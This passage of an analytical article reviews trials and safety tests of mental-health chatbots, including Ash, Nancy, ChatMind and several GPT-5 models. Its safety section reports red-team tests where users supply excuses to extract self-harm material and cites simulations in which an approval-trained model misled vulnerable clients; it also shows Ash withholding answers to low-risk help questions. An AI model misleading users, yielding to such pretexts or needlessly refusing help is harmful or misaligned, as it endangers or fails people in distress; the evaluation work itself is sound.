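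It is harder for a specialised chatbot to outperform one that merely keeps people talking than to outperform no chatbot. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in students, found a benefit for depression of 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no intervention. But when it pooled two comparisons between a chatbot called MYLO and another conversational program, MYLO had no reliable advantage. This is the pattern we would expect if conversation itself produced much of the benefit, but two comparisons are too few to settle the question, and the interval around the pooled result is wide enough to include a medium-sized effect in either direction.

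### The perinatal trial

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, December 2026) reported on a trial of a chatbot named Rosie in 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie and half got a children's book each month. After a year, the groups differed by 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.10 on the GAD-7, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

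The sample was large enough to rule out an average benefit of much more than a point on either scale. But participants had few symptoms to relieve. Their median starting scores were 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, far below the usual threshold of 10, so they couldn't have shown the 6-point fall that Therabot's users reported.

*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a report on an earlier pilot, describes a tool that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, such as whether a rash needs a doctor. Rosie is therefore also not a therapy chatbot. Better answers could plausibly calm a worried parent, and that was worth testing, but a null result is weak evidence about tools that deliver CBT. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports that Woebot, which delivers CBT, helped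 with both conditions in a randomised trial.

The participants who used Rosie most had anxiety scores 1.6 points higher than the others. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, so this isn't evidence that Rosie made anyone anxious.

### Pilots with no comparison group

Slingshot's evidence on whether Ash relieves symptoms comes from a pilot without a comparison group. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Hull works for Slingshot, and his co-authors include academics at New York University and the University of Washington. Users spent an average of nine hours with Ash. Depression fell by 0.80 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.77 during the study, and both improvements held at ten weeks, but the researchers classed 147 of the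 305 people as non-responders.

Ash's effect sizes look similar to Therabot's, but they measure change in the same people over time rather than a difference between two groups. By a similar before-and-after calculation, people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.22 / 5.94 = 0.71 standard deviations in eight weeks. The two studies may have divided by slightly different standard deviations, but a pilot of an app with no effect could have reported a result not far from Ash's if its participants were like the people on that waiting list.

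One reason is regression to the mean. Imagine 1,000 people whose usual PHQ-9 score is 10. In any fortnight, half are having a good spell and score 7, and half are having a bad one and score 13. A study that admits only people who score 10 or more will take the 500 who score 13. Six weeks later, half of them are in a good spell and half in a bad one, so their average is 10. The group has improved by 3 points although nobody has been treated and nobody's underlying depression has changed.

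The Ash pilot selected people in this way, requiring a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. It also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, which excluded anyone who tried the app, disliked it and left at once. Hull and colleagues reviewed 1,808 user records and included 305, though some of the rest were never eligible.

Spring Health, an American mental health care company, ran a smaller pilot of an early chatbot in late 2025. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger et al., 2026) reports that 125 adults used it for two weeks. The company paid them $50 a week if they reached an hour of use, and some said they kept going mainly for the money. Among those with at least mild symptoms, depression fell from 10.1 to 8.8 on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9, and anxiety fell from 10.4 to 9.2 on the GAD-7, each a drop of about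 0.32 standard deviations. Only around 40% of users agreed that the chatbot's replies helped their mental health.

People who started with worse symptoms improved more. For someone who began at 10, the researchers' model predicts a fall in depression of about 1.2 points, and for someone who began at 15, about 3.4. They take this as a sign that the chatbot could do more for sicker people. But regression to the mean produces the same slope. The expected fall with no treatment is

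(1 − r) × (x − μ)

where x is a person's first score, μ is the average of the population they come from, and r is the correlation between scores two weeks apart. If μ is 8 and r is 0.6, people who start at 10 fall by 0.8 points and people who start at 15 by 2.8, which is most of what the pilot found. With a steadier questionnaire, at r = 0.8, the falls would be half as large and would leave more for the chatbot to explain. Nobody can tell which applies without a comparison group.

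Graupensperger and colleagues, all of whom work for Spring Health and own shares in it, acknowledge this problem. They add that the improvement at high scores looks larger than the short-term changes usually seen in trials with waiting lists. They may be right, but people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.6 points in four weeks, twice the average fall in the pilot, which lasted half as long. The pilot did show that people could use the chatbot, that clinicians could review its safety alerts within two hours, and that users found it repetitive.

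### Scripted and generative tools in pooled trials

Scripted tools have been studied for longer. In the first Woebot trial, published in 2017, college students who used it for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information, but the results did not support the researchers' prediction about anxiety (*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*). Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, co-wrote the paper.

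Two recent meta-analyses, which combine results from many trials, report results for scripted tools separately. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled 15 studies and compared scripted tools with ones that run on large language models. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) pooled 29 randomised trials of CBT chatbots with 5,686 participants. Its "AI-based" category is not limited to large language models, because it includes older programs that use machine learning only to interpret what the user types. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and brackets show 95% intervals.

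| Outcome and type of tool | Du and colleagues | *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) |
| Depression, generative or AI-based | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Anxiety, scripted | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) |
| Anxiety, generative or AI-based | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

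Generative tools have the higher averages in the first column, but the intervals are too wide to show that they work better. Du's team found only three studies of generative tools for depression and five for anxiety, and the results are compatible with anything from real harm to a very large benefit. A review of trials in adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, similarly found a small but reliable effect on depression for scripted chatbots and a possibly large but unproven one for generative chatbots.

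The two columns differ on how well scripted tools work, probably because the participants differed. Du's team accepted studies of healthy people, who have few symptoms to relieve, while the CBT review included only studies of people with at least mild depression or anxiety.

The evidence is weaker for anxiety than for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression across ten studies, but only 0.03 for anxiety across eight. Therabot's large effect on anxiety is therefore unusual and needs to be replicated by a team that didn't build the tool.

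In the CBT review, chatbots did slightly better for depression against active comparisons (effect size 0.60) than against waiting lists and other passive comparisons (0.49). If attention alone explained the benefit, the effect should be smaller against active comparisons. The result gives some reason to doubt that explanation but doesn't refute it, because the difference is well within chance and the "active" comparisons ranged from usual care to a placebo program. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, mainly because the trials had weaknesses in their methods and their results varied widely.

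Few trials checked whether the benefit lasted. In the nine that measured depression again, mostly between one and three months after treatment, the chatbots' advantage was 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment across all the trials. In the eight that measured anxiety again, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

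## Do purpose-built tools relieve symptoms better than ChatGPT?

Two randomised trials have compared a purpose-built tool with ChatGPT. In the smaller trial, ChatMind and ChatGPT users improved by almost the same amount. In the larger one, users of Nancy, a Chinese-language tool, improved more than ChatGPT users. Neither result shows whether training a model for therapy makes it more effective, because the chatbots also differed in other ways.

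### ChatMind and ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave 147 English-speaking adults ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind's maker prompts a generative model to deliver solution-focused brief therapy. In each session, ChatMind asks about the user's problem and expectations, then helps them find a solution or one small step towards it.

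The researchers asked the 44 people in the ChatMind group to complete nine sessions, some of about 10 minutes and some of about 30. They asked the 60 people in the ChatGPT group to have nine conversations of at least 10 minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if they were talking to an AI therapy chatbot. The remaining 43 people only filled in questionnaires. The trial began in November 2024, when free users of ChatGPT got GPT-4o until they reached their message limit and the smaller GPT-4o mini after that. In the table, positive numbers favour the group named first.

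| Measure | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points (d = 0.47) | 2.47 points (d = 0.44) | 0.19 points (−2.20 to 2.59) |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS, 0 to 20) | 1.13 (d = 0.25) | 0.54 (d = 0.12) | 0.59 (−1.12 to 2.29) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.98 (d = 0.37) | 1.41 (d = 0.27) | 0.57 (−1.70 to 2.83) |
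| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0 to 25) | 0.64 (d = 0.12) | 1.02 (d = 0.20) | −0.38 (−2.26 to 1.50) |

Only the two PHQ-9 advantages over no chatbot were statistically significant, and neither reached the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues take as the smallest change that matters to a patient. The evidence for ChatMind's advantage is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that ChatMind is better. After correcting for eight tests, they got a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. An ordinary two-sided test with the same correction would give about 0.09. The second depression questionnaire showed no clear benefit from either chatbot.

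In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. The researchers suggest that ChatMind's rigid format and the promo code needed to open it put people off. But the ChatMind figure comes from the app's records of sessions started, whereas ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done their conversations. Some of the gap may therefore come from people who said they had talked to ChatGPT when they hadn't.

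The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people stayed in the trial. The text reports that 28 of the 44 ChatMind users completed the final survey, but a table lists 29 of them as having dropped out. The test for uneven drop-out matches the table. If the table is right, the ChatMind result depends heavily on about 15 people. Among only the people who had followed the instructions, ChatGPT did slightly better on both depression questionnaires, but this difference too could easily be due to chance.

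The researchers recruited people through Instagram advertisements, emails and notifications in VOS, a wellbeing app with the same parent company as ChatMind. Participants were not in psychiatric treatment and were mostly enthusiastic about AI. Their only reward was access to ChatMind, which the other two groups got after the trial. Someone who signed up to try ChatMind and was then told to use ChatGPT may have been disappointed, and any effect of that disappointment would favour ChatMind.

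Public and university grants paid for the study. Kuta and colleagues disclose that Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app. She also designed the intervention and recruited the participants, while researchers with no link to the company analysed the data. This conflict of interest would be a greater concern if the results had favoured ChatMind, but the team reported that it did no better than a free general assistant.

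### Why the tie does not show that they are equal

A trial this small would probably miss a moderate difference between the chatbots. Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula gives the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 44 and 60 people, d is 0.56 even if nobody drops out. The interval the researchers actually obtained for the PHQ-9 implies about 0.6.

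Differences between two chatbots are likely to be smaller than that. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a meta-analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots improved depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, compared with anything from books to no treatment. If using a chatbot improves symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation, choosing a better one may add 0.1 or 0.2. Kuta and colleagues had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2.

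The researchers did not design the study to detect differences of that size. They based their sample size on a trial of solution-focused therapy delivered by people, and calculated that 16 participants per group would be enough to detect an effect of 1.24. They describe the study as a pilot and say that detecting smaller effects was not a priority.

To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The interval for the PHQ-9 runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. A difference at either end would be about as large as the benefit of having a chatbot rather than none. Even if the two chatbots were equally effective, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to show that they are within 0.2 standard deviations of each other.

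### Nancy and ChatGPT

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, ran a larger trial with 501 Mandarin-speaking adults. All scored at least 5 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, so some had only mild symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about mental health or a waiting list for 28 days.

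Nancy runs on PsyLLM, a language model specialised for counselling. *Beyond Empathy* (2025) describes a model with the same name, but Zhu and colleagues' abstract does not say whether it is the same model. *Beyond Empathy* turned written posts into counselling dialogues, then used language models to add reasoning based on diagnostic manuals and several therapies, including CBT. If Nancy uses this model, it learned from examples of how a clinician might reason rather than directly from patients' recovery.

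After 28 days, Nancy's users scored 2.13 points lower than ChatGPT's users on the PHQ-9, which measures depression, after adjusting for starting scores (95% interval 0.59 to 3.66, d = 0.44). On the GAD-7, which measures anxiety, they scored 1.58 points lower (0.08 to 3.08, d = 0.35). The depression result is fairly strong, but the interval for anxiety only just excludes zero.

With about 125 people in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.35. The interval for the PHQ-9 is wider than expected for groups of that size, probably because some people didn't answer the final questionnaire. The wider interval corresponds to a detectable difference of about 0.45, or 2.2 points, which is almost exactly the difference the researchers found.

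A trial with this much uncertainty tends to overestimate the effect when its result is significant. If Nancy's true advantage were 1 point, such a trial would find a significant advantage only about a quarter of the time, because the estimate has to exceed about 1.5 points to be significant. The significant estimates would average about 2 points. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that Nancy did better than ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that it did better by 2 points.

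The abstract omits the version of ChatGPT, the instructions its users received, who paid for the trial, and whether any of the researchers helped build Nancy. The instructions could matter a great deal. Someone told to discuss their worries with ChatGPT three times a week gets something close to a course of support, while someone told only that they may use it might use it for things unrelated to their mental health.

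### How ChatGPT and the e-book compared with waiting

The abstract compares Nancy with each of the other groups but not those groups with each other. Subtraction gives a good estimate of the missing differences. Nancy's users scored 2.95 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list and 2.13 lower than ChatGPT's users, so ChatGPT's users scored about 0.82 lower than the waiting list. The intervals for differences derived this way are approximate because they have to be worked out from the published intervals.

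| Comparison (positive numbers favour the group named first) | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy against waiting list, published | 2.95 (1.54 to 4.35) | 1.90 (0.56 to 3.24) |
| Nancy against e-book, published | 5.81 (4.38 to 7.23) | 3.35 (2.00 to 4.70) |
| ChatGPT against waiting list, derived | 0.82 (−0.7 to 2.3) | 0.32 (−1.2 to 1.8) |
| ChatGPT against e-book, derived | 3.68 (2.2 to 5.2) | 1.77 (0.3 to 3.3) |
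| Waiting list against e-book, derived | 2.86 (1.5 to 4.3) | 1.45 (0.1 to 2.8) |

ChatGPT's small advantage over waiting could easily be chance. Strangely, people who got an e-book about mental health ended up nearly 3 points more depressed than people who got nothing, a gap far too large to be chance. In Limbic's trial, by contrast, people who used a digital workbook improved about as much as people who used the company's app.

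Disappointment may be part of the reason. Someone who joins a chatbot study and receives a book has little to look forward to, while someone on the waiting list can still expect the chatbot. Reading about symptoms could also make people notice more of their own. But either effect would have to be very strong to add 3 points in four weeks.

Drop-out could also have biased the result. When people did not answer the last questionnaire, the researchers' software estimated their scores from the answers of similar people. If the e-book readers who felt better were the ones who stopped answering, those estimates would make the whole group look more depressed than it was. Zhu and colleagues found consistent results among people who had followed the study's instructions, but that check would not remove this bias.

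Swapped labels in the abstract could also explain the result. If the e-book and waiting list labels were switched, the true order on both questionnaires would be Nancy, ChatGPT, e-book and waiting list, as most researchers would predict. There is no direct evidence of a swap, but it would mean that ChatGPT beat the waiting list by 3.68 points instead of 0.82. The apparent finding that ChatGPT barely helped therefore depends on the labels being correct. The comparison between Nancy and ChatGPT does not.

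Nancy's very large advantage over the e-book (d = 1.10) should not be used to advertise the tool. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of control groups, warns that researchers often compare highly engaging chatbots with minimal educational material, which can bias the results.

Zhu and colleagues also measured positive and negative affect (how much people felt pleasant and unpleasant emotions) and found no significant differences between the groups. This fits poorly with the large differences in symptoms, because people who have become much less depressed than others would normally also report fewer unpleasant emotions.

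### Equal empathy and unequal symptoms

Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathic, with average scores of 35.49 and 34.92, although users' symptoms differed between the two. This comparison is the closest either trial comes to testing whether pleasing users differs from relieving their symptoms.

This pattern could arise if both chatbots responded warmly but only one gave the user something useful to do. For example, a woman who hasn't answered her friends' messages for three weeks might tell both chatbots that she feels ashamed. Both would say that her shame makes sense, and she would rate both highly for empathy. One would then talk with her about the shame every evening. The other would help her write two lines to one friend, and the two friends would meet for coffee a few days later. Suhas and colleagues saw a similar gap between acknowledging distress and treating it well.

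The tie in empathy is less certain than the two averages suggest. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies a confidence interval for the difference of about −0.27 to 0.41 standard deviations, so Nancy's advantage in empathy could be nearly as large as its 0.44 advantage in depression. An interval this wide would be expected if only about 65 people in each group had given a rating. If the missing people had quit because they disliked their chatbot, the averages would be a poor measure of how all its users felt.

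Engagement, unlike empathy, slightly favoured Nancy. On days when people used the chatbots, Nancy's users typically had 17.21 conversational turns and ChatGPT's users 16.39. A randomly chosen Nancy user would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen ChatGPT user about 64% of the time. But the difference is less than one turn per day of use, which seems too small to explain a 2-point gap in depression. The number of days people used each chatbot would be more informative, because ten short conversations spread over a month may help more than two long ones.

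Anyone choosing between the tools with an A/B test based on turns per day would therefore have chosen the one that also relieved symptoms more. This result doesn't make turns a good measure of recovery in general. In Kuta's trial, ChatGPT users completed more of their assigned conversations but did not improve more.

### Can both trials be right?

The two trials' results are statistically compatible, though they look contradictory. Nancy's 2.13-point advantage over ChatGPT lies within the interval for ChatMind's advantage. Even if the true advantage were the same in both trials, results this uncertain would differ by at least this much nearly one time in five.

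The two trials also found similar advantages for purpose-built tools over no chatbot, at 2.67 points on the PHQ-9 for ChatMind and 2.95 for Nancy. Their results for ChatGPT differed more. It beat no chatbot by 2.47 points in Kuta's trial and by about 0.82 in Zhu's. If the difference is real, the instructions may explain it, because Kuta's team had told people to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot. The language, the version of ChatGPT or the suspected error in the waiting-list figures could also explain the difference.

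Another possible explanation is how each tool was specialised. ChatMind is a general model with therapeutic prompts, while Nancy runs on a model specialised for counselling. ChatMind tied with ChatGPT and Nancy beat it, which fits Sword Health's argument that instructions are a poor substitute for training. However, Kuta and colleagues do not name the model behind ChatMind, and Nancy may have differed from ChatGPT in its session structure, reminders or appearance as well as its training. Two trials that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered.

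Both trials may also be out of date as guides to which product to use, because developers keep changing both kinds of chatbot.

### Other trials that come close

A few other randomised trials use a general model but do not compare it with a purpose-built tool. *Self-help AI psychological counseling system* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with detailed counselling prompts in a two-week trial of 202 people, using two versions of the counsellor, one more human-like than the other. Compared with the control group, people who used the AI counsellor had less depression, anxiety and loneliness in the short term, but only the improvement in anxiety lasted to a follow-up one week later.

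The human-like version relieved loneliness better, and the other version reduced stress better. The trial is a useful precedent because the researchers varied one feature of a chatbot and measured its effect on several problems. The finding also suggests that the best design depends on what troubles the user. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what the counselling prompts added.

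The student trial described in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* compared an AI platform with group therapy, but had no group using a general assistant. The Therabot trial had no such group either, and the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* recommends that future research include an active control. A trial listed by Syfrah (2025) is designed to show what a general assistant adds to treatment by a person. Patients use a chatbot like ChatGPT alongside their regular therapy, and the trial measures depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) after four and eight weeks.

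### A trial to isolate the training objective

To find out whether the training objective affects recovery, researchers would have to change that objective and keep everything else the same. They can't do this with ChatGPT, because outsiders cannot retrain it from scratch for a different purpose and OpenAI may replace the model during a trial. A strong open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further, would work better.

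The researchers would make two versions of the model. The model would first write pairs of replies to thousands of messages from people who had agreed to take part. For the approval version, users would choose the reply they liked better. For the clinical version, therapists would use a written guide to choose the reply they thought more likely to help. Engineers would then train both versions with the same messages, the same number of choices and the same limit on how far training can move the model from its original behaviour.

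The therapists' choices are only predictions about what will help. The researchers could later use PHQ-9 scores to choose among several clinical versions. To keep the comparison fair, they would then have to use user ratings to choose among the same number of approval versions.

Both versions would have the same system prompt, session plan, app, name, voice and reminders. Differences that result from the training should remain. For example, if therapists prefer shorter replies with more questions, the clinical version will learn to write them, and making both versions' replies the same length would remove part of the effect under study.

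The participants would not know which version they had, whereas people in Kuta's trial knew whether they were using ChatMind or ChatGPT. Expectations do not always determine the outcome. In a study described in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), participants expected to improve more with a human therapist, but social anxiety fell almost as much when AI provided the feedback. The researchers should still ask people after the first session how much they expect to improve, in case one version makes a better first impression.

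The main outcome would be the PHQ-9 score after eight weeks in people who started with at least moderate depression. An interviewer who didn't know which version a person had used would also assess their symptoms and daily life, to help detect a chatbot that had improved people's questionnaire answers but not their symptoms. Users would rate each session, and the app would record return visits, so the researchers could see whether the version with better ratings or retention also relieved symptoms more.

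A difference of 1 point on the PHQ-9 would be small for one person but important across millions of users. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, this difference is a d of 0.2, and the trial would need about 393 people in each group at the end to detect it. Kuta's trial lost 37% of its participants even by the more favourable count. With the same loss, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,250 people. They would also have to contact people who stopped using the chatbot, and pay them for completing questionnaires rather than for chatting, to keep drop-out from distorting the comparison.

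The version trained on approval poses an ethical problem, because in Williams and colleagues' simulations a model trained this way learned to mislead the clients who depended on it most. Both groups would need the same crisis detection, staff to read worrying conversations and an independent committee with the power to stop the trial.

If the approval version got better ratings and the clinical version relieved more depression, the trial would provide the first direct evidence, in people who are ill, that the two objectives conflict. If symptoms improved equally, a good session plan might matter more than specialised training, and small companies could spend their money on the plan instead. The approval version might even relieve more depression, because people who like a chatbot may tell it more and do more of the exercises. The researchers should measure symptoms again after six months,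 since relief that depends on a nightly conversation may fade when the reminders stop.

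## Which kind is safer in a crisis?

Nobody has shown that purpose-built tools as a group are safer in a crisis than general-purpose assistants. Slingshot AI reports that its own purpose-built tool, Ash, gave far fewer harmful replies than three OpenAI models. An independent psychiatrist tried ten chatbots and found little difference between the two kinds. The most detailed tests of 2026 covered only general-purpose models.

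Trials that measure symptoms can't show which kind is safer in a crisis, because only a handful of emergencies occur among a few hundred volunteers. Researchers therefore send chatbots prepared messages, use software to simulate a suicidal user, or check real conversations for warning signs the chatbot missed.

### Slingshot's tests of Ash and GPT-5

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with four published sets of messages. One set has 30 questions about suicide. Another, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has 30 requests for harmful material about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. The other two contain plainly unsafe requests and longer exchanges in which the user tries to argue the model out of refusing. The researchers repeated each test 100 times per model because answers to the same question can vary,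 and GPT-4o judged the replies.

The researchers tested the OpenAI models without a system prompt, except in one extra run of GPT-5 with safety instructions. They intended this to match typical use, but ChatGPT runs with OpenAI's instructions and switches to a slower reasoning model in some cases of acute distress. They also tested Ash without its separate risk classifier and crisis banner. The study therefore compares the underlying models, and either product might do better in practice.

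All four models gave safe replies to at least 99.95% of the plainly unsafe requests. GPT-4 once scored 89% on the same test. In the longer exchanges about suicide, Ash gave one unsafe reply out of 1,100 and GPT-5.2 gave 12, or about 1%. Each model's 1,100 replies came from 100 conversations of 11 turns each, so as many as 12 of GPT-5.2's conversations may have included an unsafe reply.

The models differed much more in their replies to requests for harmful material. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful replies to the original request, and the second is the share after the user gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request.

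| Topic | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.4%, then 10% | 12%, then 13% | 44%, then 54% | 29%, then 23% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4%, then 18% | 18%, then 34% | 58%, then 83% | 54%, then 52% |
| Drugs | 9.9%, then 8.8% | 31%, then 45% | 54%, then 69% | 45%, then 43% |

Ash did best in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends on which model it is compared with. The headline figures for this test compare Ash with GPT-5.2, which did much worse than GPT-5 on the original requests. On self-harm, adding a simple excuse to the request raised Ash's rate from 0.4% to 10%, which nearly eliminated its lead over GPT-5.

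All 18 counts of harmful replies in the OpenAI figures are exact multiples of ten, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if each figure is based on about 1,000 replies, as it should be. Ash's counts include 4, 84 and 99. The researchers may have rounded the OpenAI percentages before converting them to counts, or counted a smaller number of replies several times. If there were only about 100 replies per topic, the gap between 10% and 13% could easily be due to chance, though the large gaps would still be too large to explain that way.

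GPT-4o, the judge, also counted replies that offered to produce more material. Before the excuse, 3% of Ash's replies did so, compared with 48% of GPT-5's and 91% of GPT-5.2's. Such offers are alarming when the subject is self-harm. However, GPT-4o counted any offer of another task, so some may have been harmless, such as help with finding a local service.

### The suicide questions by level of risk

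The 30 suicide questions come from an earlier study led by Ryan McBain, in which 13 clinicians rated how risky each would be to answer. Stamatis and colleagues measured how often each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating | Main subjects | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (6 questions) | Carrying out an attempt | 0.2% | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| High (5) | Lethality | 0% | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
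| Medium (10) | Access to means; advice for someone with suicidal thoughts | 18.3% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| Low (5) | Warning signs, support services, helping a friend | 26.6% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Very low (4) | Statistics and public policy | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 | | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |

Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered the most dangerous questions. GPT-5.1's rate was higher because of a single question, which it answered 81% of the time. McBain had found the same pattern in the chatbots he tested, and called it "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

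Ash's advantage is on high-risk questions, which it never answered directly, while GPT-5 did so a third of the time. A specialised model that reliably withholds direct answers to such questions is safer in that respect.

But the overall averages greatly exaggerate the difference in safety. In their abstract, the researchers present Ash's 11.3% and GPT-5's 54.4% as rates of "enabling or harmful content", although both averages include answers to questions about national statistics. Summed over the 30 questions, GPT-5's rates exceed Ash's by 1,294 percentage points, and more than half of that gap (691 points) comes from the nine questions that clinicians rated low or very low risk, which are fairly safe to answer.

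McBain's team wanted chatbots to answer low-risk questions directly and refuse high-risk ones, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. GPT-5 follows that pattern closely. Its rate of direct answers falls with each increase in risk, from 100% to zero. Ash directly answered about 5% of the very-low-risk questions and a larger share of the medium-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash adjusts more appropriately as the risk rises, but their own figures suggest the opposite.

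Slingshot could reasonably argue that someone who asks a therapy app how many people die by suicide may be thinking about their own death, and that a good therapist would ask what prompted the question. The judge would count asking this as an indirect reply, just as it would count a refusal. But it counted a reply as direct if it gave the information along with a crisis line, so a direct reply could still show care.

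That defence is weaker for low-risk questions. Someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend needs an answer, but Ash answered only about a quarter of low-risk questions directly. Its caution does harm if the person gives up and asks nobody else.

Whether Ash's caution is worth its cost depends on how much worse a dangerous answer is than a needless evasion. On the 11 questions rated high or very high, choosing Ash over GPT-5 cuts direct answers from 15% to 0.1%. On the nine rated low or very low, it raises withheld answers from 6% to 83%. If people asked both groups of questions equally often, Ash would be the better choice as long as one dangerous answer did more than

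(83 − 6) / (15 − 0.1) ≈ 5

times the harm of one needless evasion. Most clinicians would probably put the ratio far above five. But if harmless questions were 50 times as common, it would have to exceed about 250. GPT-5's record on the very-high-risk questions also suggests that a model can refuse the worst requests and still give out statistics, so some of Ash's caution looks unnecessary.

### The audit of real Ash conversations

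Stamatis and colleagues also searched for missed cases in 20,000 real Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might mention suicide or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already detected a risk in 456 of them. Psychologists read the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three missed cases involved self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

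In one of the three, the only sign was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, the user's urge passed during the conversation, and the user later left a grateful comment.

The published miss rate of 0.38% is three misses out of 800 flagged conversations. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, so at most 536 were real cases. The miss rate among real cases is therefore at least 3 / 536, or 0.56%, which is still low.

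The audit is also the best evidence so far for having two separate safety systems. Among the flagged conversations, the classifier missed at least 80 of 536 real cases, or 15%, and the conversational model caught 96% of those. One user explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm, then later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed these messages, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

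The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the language model did not flag. In December, they reviewed a conversation only if the model had flagged it in at least three of its four readings, whereas one was enough in September. This narrower search may partly explain December's perfect record. The audit also did not count false alarms, so it can't show how often Ash sent a crisis message to someone who was only having a bad day.

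No company has published an equivalent figure for a general-purpose assistant, and outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's conversations at will. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning and by what percentage poor replies fell after an update, but the rate of missed cases can't be calculated from a percentage fall. Even if OpenAI published that rate, it would be hard to compare with Ash's because people bring different problems to the two products. Up to 2.7% of the Ash conversations were flagged and involved a real risk, and the share would be much lower for a service that people use mostly for recipes and code.

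Chatbots are also hard to compare with human care. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, discusses the audit in a column, *Chatbot Safety* (2026). He writes that around half of those who die by suicide were already receiving psychiatric or psychological treatment, and that most deny suicidal intent when asked. An audit of transcripts can't detect a risk that the user never expresses.

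### Ten chatbots and three troubled teenagers

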